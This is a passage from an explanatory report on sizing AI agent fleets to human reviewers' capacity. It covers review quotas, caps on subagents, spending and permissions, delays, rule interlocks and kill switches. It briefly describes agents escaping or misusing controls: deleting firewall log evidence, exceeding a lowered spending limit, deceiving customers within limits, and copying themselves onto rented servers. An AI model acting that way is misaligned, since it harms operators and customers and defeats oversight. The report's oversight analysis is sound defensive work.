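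Bodkin and colleagues doubt that the method will scale easily beyond the leading AI companies, but a simpler version might suit an ordinary fleet of agents. An auditor could pick one of the team's 50 deployments and ask, for example, what its agents do when a supplier's website is down, who can raise their spending limit, and how the team would notice a duplicate payment. Each of the five would have to be ready to answer such questions about ten deployments. Good answers wouldn't prove that the agents behave well, but the team's approvals mean little without them.

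## Limiting agents to what can be overseen

An operator whose people can't keep up with its agents can run fewer agents or give them less power. The team of five can do 900 reviews a day. To review 5% of its agents' irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, it can cut its 2,000 agents to 1,500 or let each take fewer of these actions. Limits on subagents, spending and permissions reduce the need for review, but all have gaps. An emergency stop works only if the operator has prepared for it.

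### Sizing a fleet to its reviewers

The largest fleet the team can run is

*N* = *C*/(*r* × *k*)

where *C* is the number of reviews a day, *r* the share of irreversible actions the team wants to review, and *k* the number of such actions each agent takes a day. About 1% of the fleet's actions are irreversible, or 12 per agent per day, so *N* = 900/(0.05 × 12) = 1,500.

The team's 900 reviews a day are enough for 18,000 irreversible actions, but its 2,000 agents take 24,000. The team can shut down 500 agents, limit every agent to nine irreversible actions a day, or add two reviewers. It can also bar 500 agents from irreversible actions and give them only work such as research and drafting.

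| Share of irreversible actions reviewed | Largest fleet for five people | Irreversible actions per agent per day, with 2,000 agents | People needed for 2,000 agents at 12 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 0.45 | 134 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 9 | 7 |
| 3.75% | 2,000 | 12 | 5 |
| 1% | 7,500 | 45 | 2 |

These figures assume the team does nothing else. If it reserves 300 reviews for a random sample of ordinary actions, the largest fleet it can oversee at 5% falls to 1,000 agents. If instead each agent needs ten minutes of help every 20 days, help and review together take 1.7 minutes per agent per day, so the team's 1,800 minutes a day are enough for 1,058 agents.

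The team can use its reviews better by checking different shares of different kinds of action. Suppose each agent makes one large payment every five days. Reviewing all the large payments and 2% of the other irreversible actions takes 0.436 reviews per agent per day, so the team could supervise 2,064 agents.

Reviewing 5% of irreversible actions also catches fewer than 5% of the bad ones. If reviewers recognise 13.6% of the bad actions they read, they catch 0.68% of all bad irreversible actions, or one in 147.

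The team could instead decide what share of all bad actions it wants to catch, then size the fleet according to its reviewers' tested catch rate. If reviewers catch only 5% of the bad actions they see, the team would have to cut the fleet from 1,500 agents to about 550 to keep catching 0.68% of all bad actions. It then couldn't add agents until it added reviewers, improved their catch rate or reduced the number of irreversible actions.

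### Official guidance and proposed caps

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released this guidance on 1 May 2026 jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It also advises organisations to expand agents' autonomy in stages, reduce it again after failures, and consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent. In August, after an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice.

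Under the joint guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, in advance. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance acknowledges that agents can outpace human monitoring but sets no maximum number of agents per person. Its approval rule can still severely limit the size of a fleet. If all 12 of an agent's daily irreversible actions counted as high-impact, the team could run only 75 agents.

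A proposal by Reid and colleagues comes closest to tying the size of a fleet to proven oversight. The operator sets a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. With 2,000 agents, the team would need 1,200 reviews a day at 5%, so its backlog would grow by 300 a day until the operator acted.

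A limit based only on the backlog would fail if reviewers approved actions without reading them. Reid and colleagues also track how many planted errors reviewers catch, which is the better test. The proposal doesn't specify how low that number may fall before an operator must pause agents.

### Limits on what agents can do

#### Caps on subagents

If agents can create subagents without limit, a fleet can outgrow its reviewers without anyone deciding to enlarge it. A cap can prevent this, but it has to cover both the number of subagents per agent and the levels of delegation. If each agent can have three subagents at once, and each of those can have three more, one agent can become a group of 13, and the team's fleet of 2,000 can grow to 26,000. With a third level, it can grow to 80,000.

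Blycha and colleagues want operators to write both limits into an agent's mandate, and software to check the mandate before any new agent starts. The group also has to share one daily allowance of irreversible actions, because 13 agents with 12 each could take 156.

A cap on simultaneous subagents still allows many short-lived ones. An agent limited to three at a time could start 4,320 a day if each ran for a minute. A cap built into the operator's software also won't stop an agent that can rent a server and start a copy of itself there.

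#### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit can hold each agent to nine irreversible actions a day. The tenth would wait until the next day or go to a person. A shared allowance of 18,000 a day would be more flexible, since some agents need more than others, but one malfunctioning agent could use it up and stall the rest. The team probably needs both limits.

Spending limits cap the loss from payments nobody reviews, so the team can review fewer small payments. If each agent can spend €100 a day, a fault in all 2,000 could still cost €200,000 in a day, so the fleet needs a total limit too. Spending is also a poor measure of some harms, such as emailing a confidential customer list to the wrong person, which costs nothing to do.

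The software has to check an agent's spending limit at the moment of payment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The paper also notes that thresholds are hard to set, because a low one can interrupt legitimate work at the end of the month and a high one may stop an agent only after most of the damage is done.

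#### Narrow permissions

An agent that can't make payments needs no payment reviews. Restricting permissions therefore reduces the need for review more than any other limit, if the operator keeps the permissions up to date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across the whole system. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, deleting evidence in the logs. Permission to change only the files the update needs would have prevented this.

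Narrow permissions can fail when agents work together, because an agent that can't make payments may ask one that can. Security researchers call the second agent a "confused deputy". To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend checking at every privileged action whether a person with the necessary authority approved the request. The joint guidance also recommends setting delegated permissions to expire and recording who granted them. Maintaining these controls takes work, and a busy team may grant broad permissions to avoid it.

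#### Delays before irreversible steps

A delay lets each review prevent more harm, though it doesn't reduce the number of reviews. If the team holds payments and deletions for a day, one bad action in the sample can reveal a faulty configuration in time to cancel the about 1,200 pending actions of all 100 agents that share it.

The delay is useless if nobody reviews the work before it ends. If all five people work the same six hours, a 12-hour hold that begins at the end of their shift expires before anyone returns. The hold would need to last at least 18 hours, plus time to review. Many tasks can't wait that long, and staff will probably ask for exceptions until the exceptions cover most of the work.

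#### Actions that can be undone

The team can also replace irreversible actions with reversible ones. For example, three of each agent's 12 irreversible actions might be deletions. If the software instead moves those files to a recycle bin for 30 days, each agent has nine irreversible actions left. The team can then keep all 2,000 agents within its 5% rule without losing output.

Keeping deleted items in a bin for 30 days works only if someone notices the mistake in that time and the agents can't empty the bin. Undoing a change also becomes harder as other agents act on it. If an agent changes a price and 40 others send quotes based on the new price, restoring the old one won't withdraw the quotes.

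### Rules enforced at the moment of action

All these limits require software that checks each action before it happens. Blycha and colleagues propose attaching a "legal interlock" to each agent to do this. The accountable person sets rules in advance for what the agent may do, much as an investor sets the prices at which a broker should buy and sell. The software then applies those rules at the agent's speed, so people handle only the cases the rules can't settle.

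Fixed rules suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a payment is above a limit, a supplier is on an approved list or a permission has expired. A rule gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, so an auditor can repeat the check later. It takes judgment to decide whether a message misleads a customer or whether an agent has kept to the spirit of its task. An online shop's agent could stay within every spending limit, deal only with approved suppliers and still deceive its customers.

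Blycha and colleagues suggest pairing a broad standard with a narrow rule. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and also check in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. The software can enforce the check-ins, while a person or an AI model judges whether the agent met the broader standard. An AI model used this way will miss some violations and raise some false alarms, like any other monitor.

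Cases that need a person can quickly exceed the team's capacity. At ten minutes each, the team can decide 180 a day, or 0.75% of its fleet's irreversible actions. If the rules left 1% of those actions undecided, the team would have 240 cases a day. Under the proposal, when a group of agents refers too many cases, the software narrows what the group may do or stops it from creating more agents. Requiring a second approver instead would add to the team's workload.

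The proposal also includes software that learns from the accountable person's decisions. It can tighten the rules by itself but needs the person's consent to loosen them. If the person consistently approves a type of action, the software can suggest allowing it without asking each time. This is risky when people approve without reading. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and software that learned from them might suggest allowing such commands.

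Nobody has yet tested the whole design. Blycha and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a layer of fixed rules improved the answers of all four AI models, across about 12,600 scored responses. Those models answered single questions from the public and took no actions, so the result is weak evidence of how such rules would work for a fleet of agents.

### Stopping a whole group

Some faults get past every limit, and the team may then have to stop many agents at once. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this may not work. Someone has to specify the trigger for an automatic kill switch in advance, which is difficult when agents encounter new situations. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and irreversible actions may leave none. The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a stop button or similar procedure can halt them in a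 safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues think this is difficult for agents, and point out that the Act doesn't require deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to implement the providers' oversight measures.

The objection to rollbacks is hard to answer, since a refund from a fraudster depends on the fraudster returning the money. The objection to kill switches is weaker. A trigger based on total spending or the number of deletions can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, and a person can press a button without any predefined trigger. But if someone takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop the fleet, the agents take another 50,000 actions, about 500 of them irreversible. Even a late stop can prevent further harm. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to have both kill switches and ways to restore the last known safe state.

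To stop a group quickly, the team needs several things in place beforehand:

- **A current list of agents.** It should show each agent's configuration and which agent started it, so that the team can stop the 100 agents with a faulty instruction and leave the other 1,900 running.
- **A control point the agents can't change.** If all payments, deletions and outgoing messages pass through it, the team can block a group's actions even if the agents keep running. It can also cancel actions that are still waiting.
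- **A stop signal that reaches subagents.** Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can keep running unseen after their parent stops. They recommend passing the signal down the chain and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.
- **Someone on duty with the authority to stop agents.** The team has to cover all 24 hours.
- **A plan for unfinished work.** An agent may have paid an invoice without recording the payment. Whichever agent takes over could pay it again.
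- **Rehearsals.** Blycha and colleagues recommend practising for each class of agent and measuring the time between withdrawing its authority and the moment it actually stops.

Withdrawing a parent agent's credentials can also disable its subagents' credentials, but it won't stop a copy running elsewhere with stolen credentials. Staff may hesitate to stop 2,000 agents because of a suspicion. At $22 an agent-hour, pausing them for an hour loses work that would have cost $44,000 to run. Switching the agents to read-only access is often a better first step, because they can continue some of their work while someone investigates.

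### Whether the limits cost too much

People use agents because agents can work without supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can undermine this advantage. Similarly, Reid and colleagues note that organisations that restrict an agent until it passes a conventional risk assessment tend to leave it only narrow, procedural tasks. Limits may also put careful operators at a disadvantage, since their competitors can run more agents and finish sooner.

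An operator that can afford a fleet of expensive agents can usually also afford to have people review the most dangerous actions. The team's agents cost $22 an hour each, or about $1.06 million a day for the whole fleet. If a reviewer costs $1,000 a day, which is a guess, the two extra people needed to review 5% of irreversible actions would add 0.2% to that cost. Approving every irreversible action would take 134 people and add about 13%.

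If agents cost $1 an hour, the whole fleet would cost $48,000 a day, and 134 reviewers would cost nearly three times as much. The operator also can't immediately hire people who know the system, and reviewers who catch 13.6% of bad actions may not be worth hiring. In these cases the operator has more reason to restrict permissions and make actions reversible, since both reduce the need for reviewers. Most of these limits wouldn't affect the roughly 99% of the fleet's actions that are already reversible.

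The competitive disadvantage is harder to avoid. Much of the harm from a carelessly run fleet falls on other people, so its operator may save money by skipping oversight. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem where agents draw on a shared resource, and an organisation that restrains its own agents loses out to those that don't. They want the shared environment to enforce limits on everyone. A marketplace could, for instance, hold every large order for an hour, so that no participant would lose business to a faster rival by waiting. A law could also limit the number of irreversible actions per reviewer. Operators couldn't evade this limit by merging agents, but they could evade a fixed ratio of agents to people that way.
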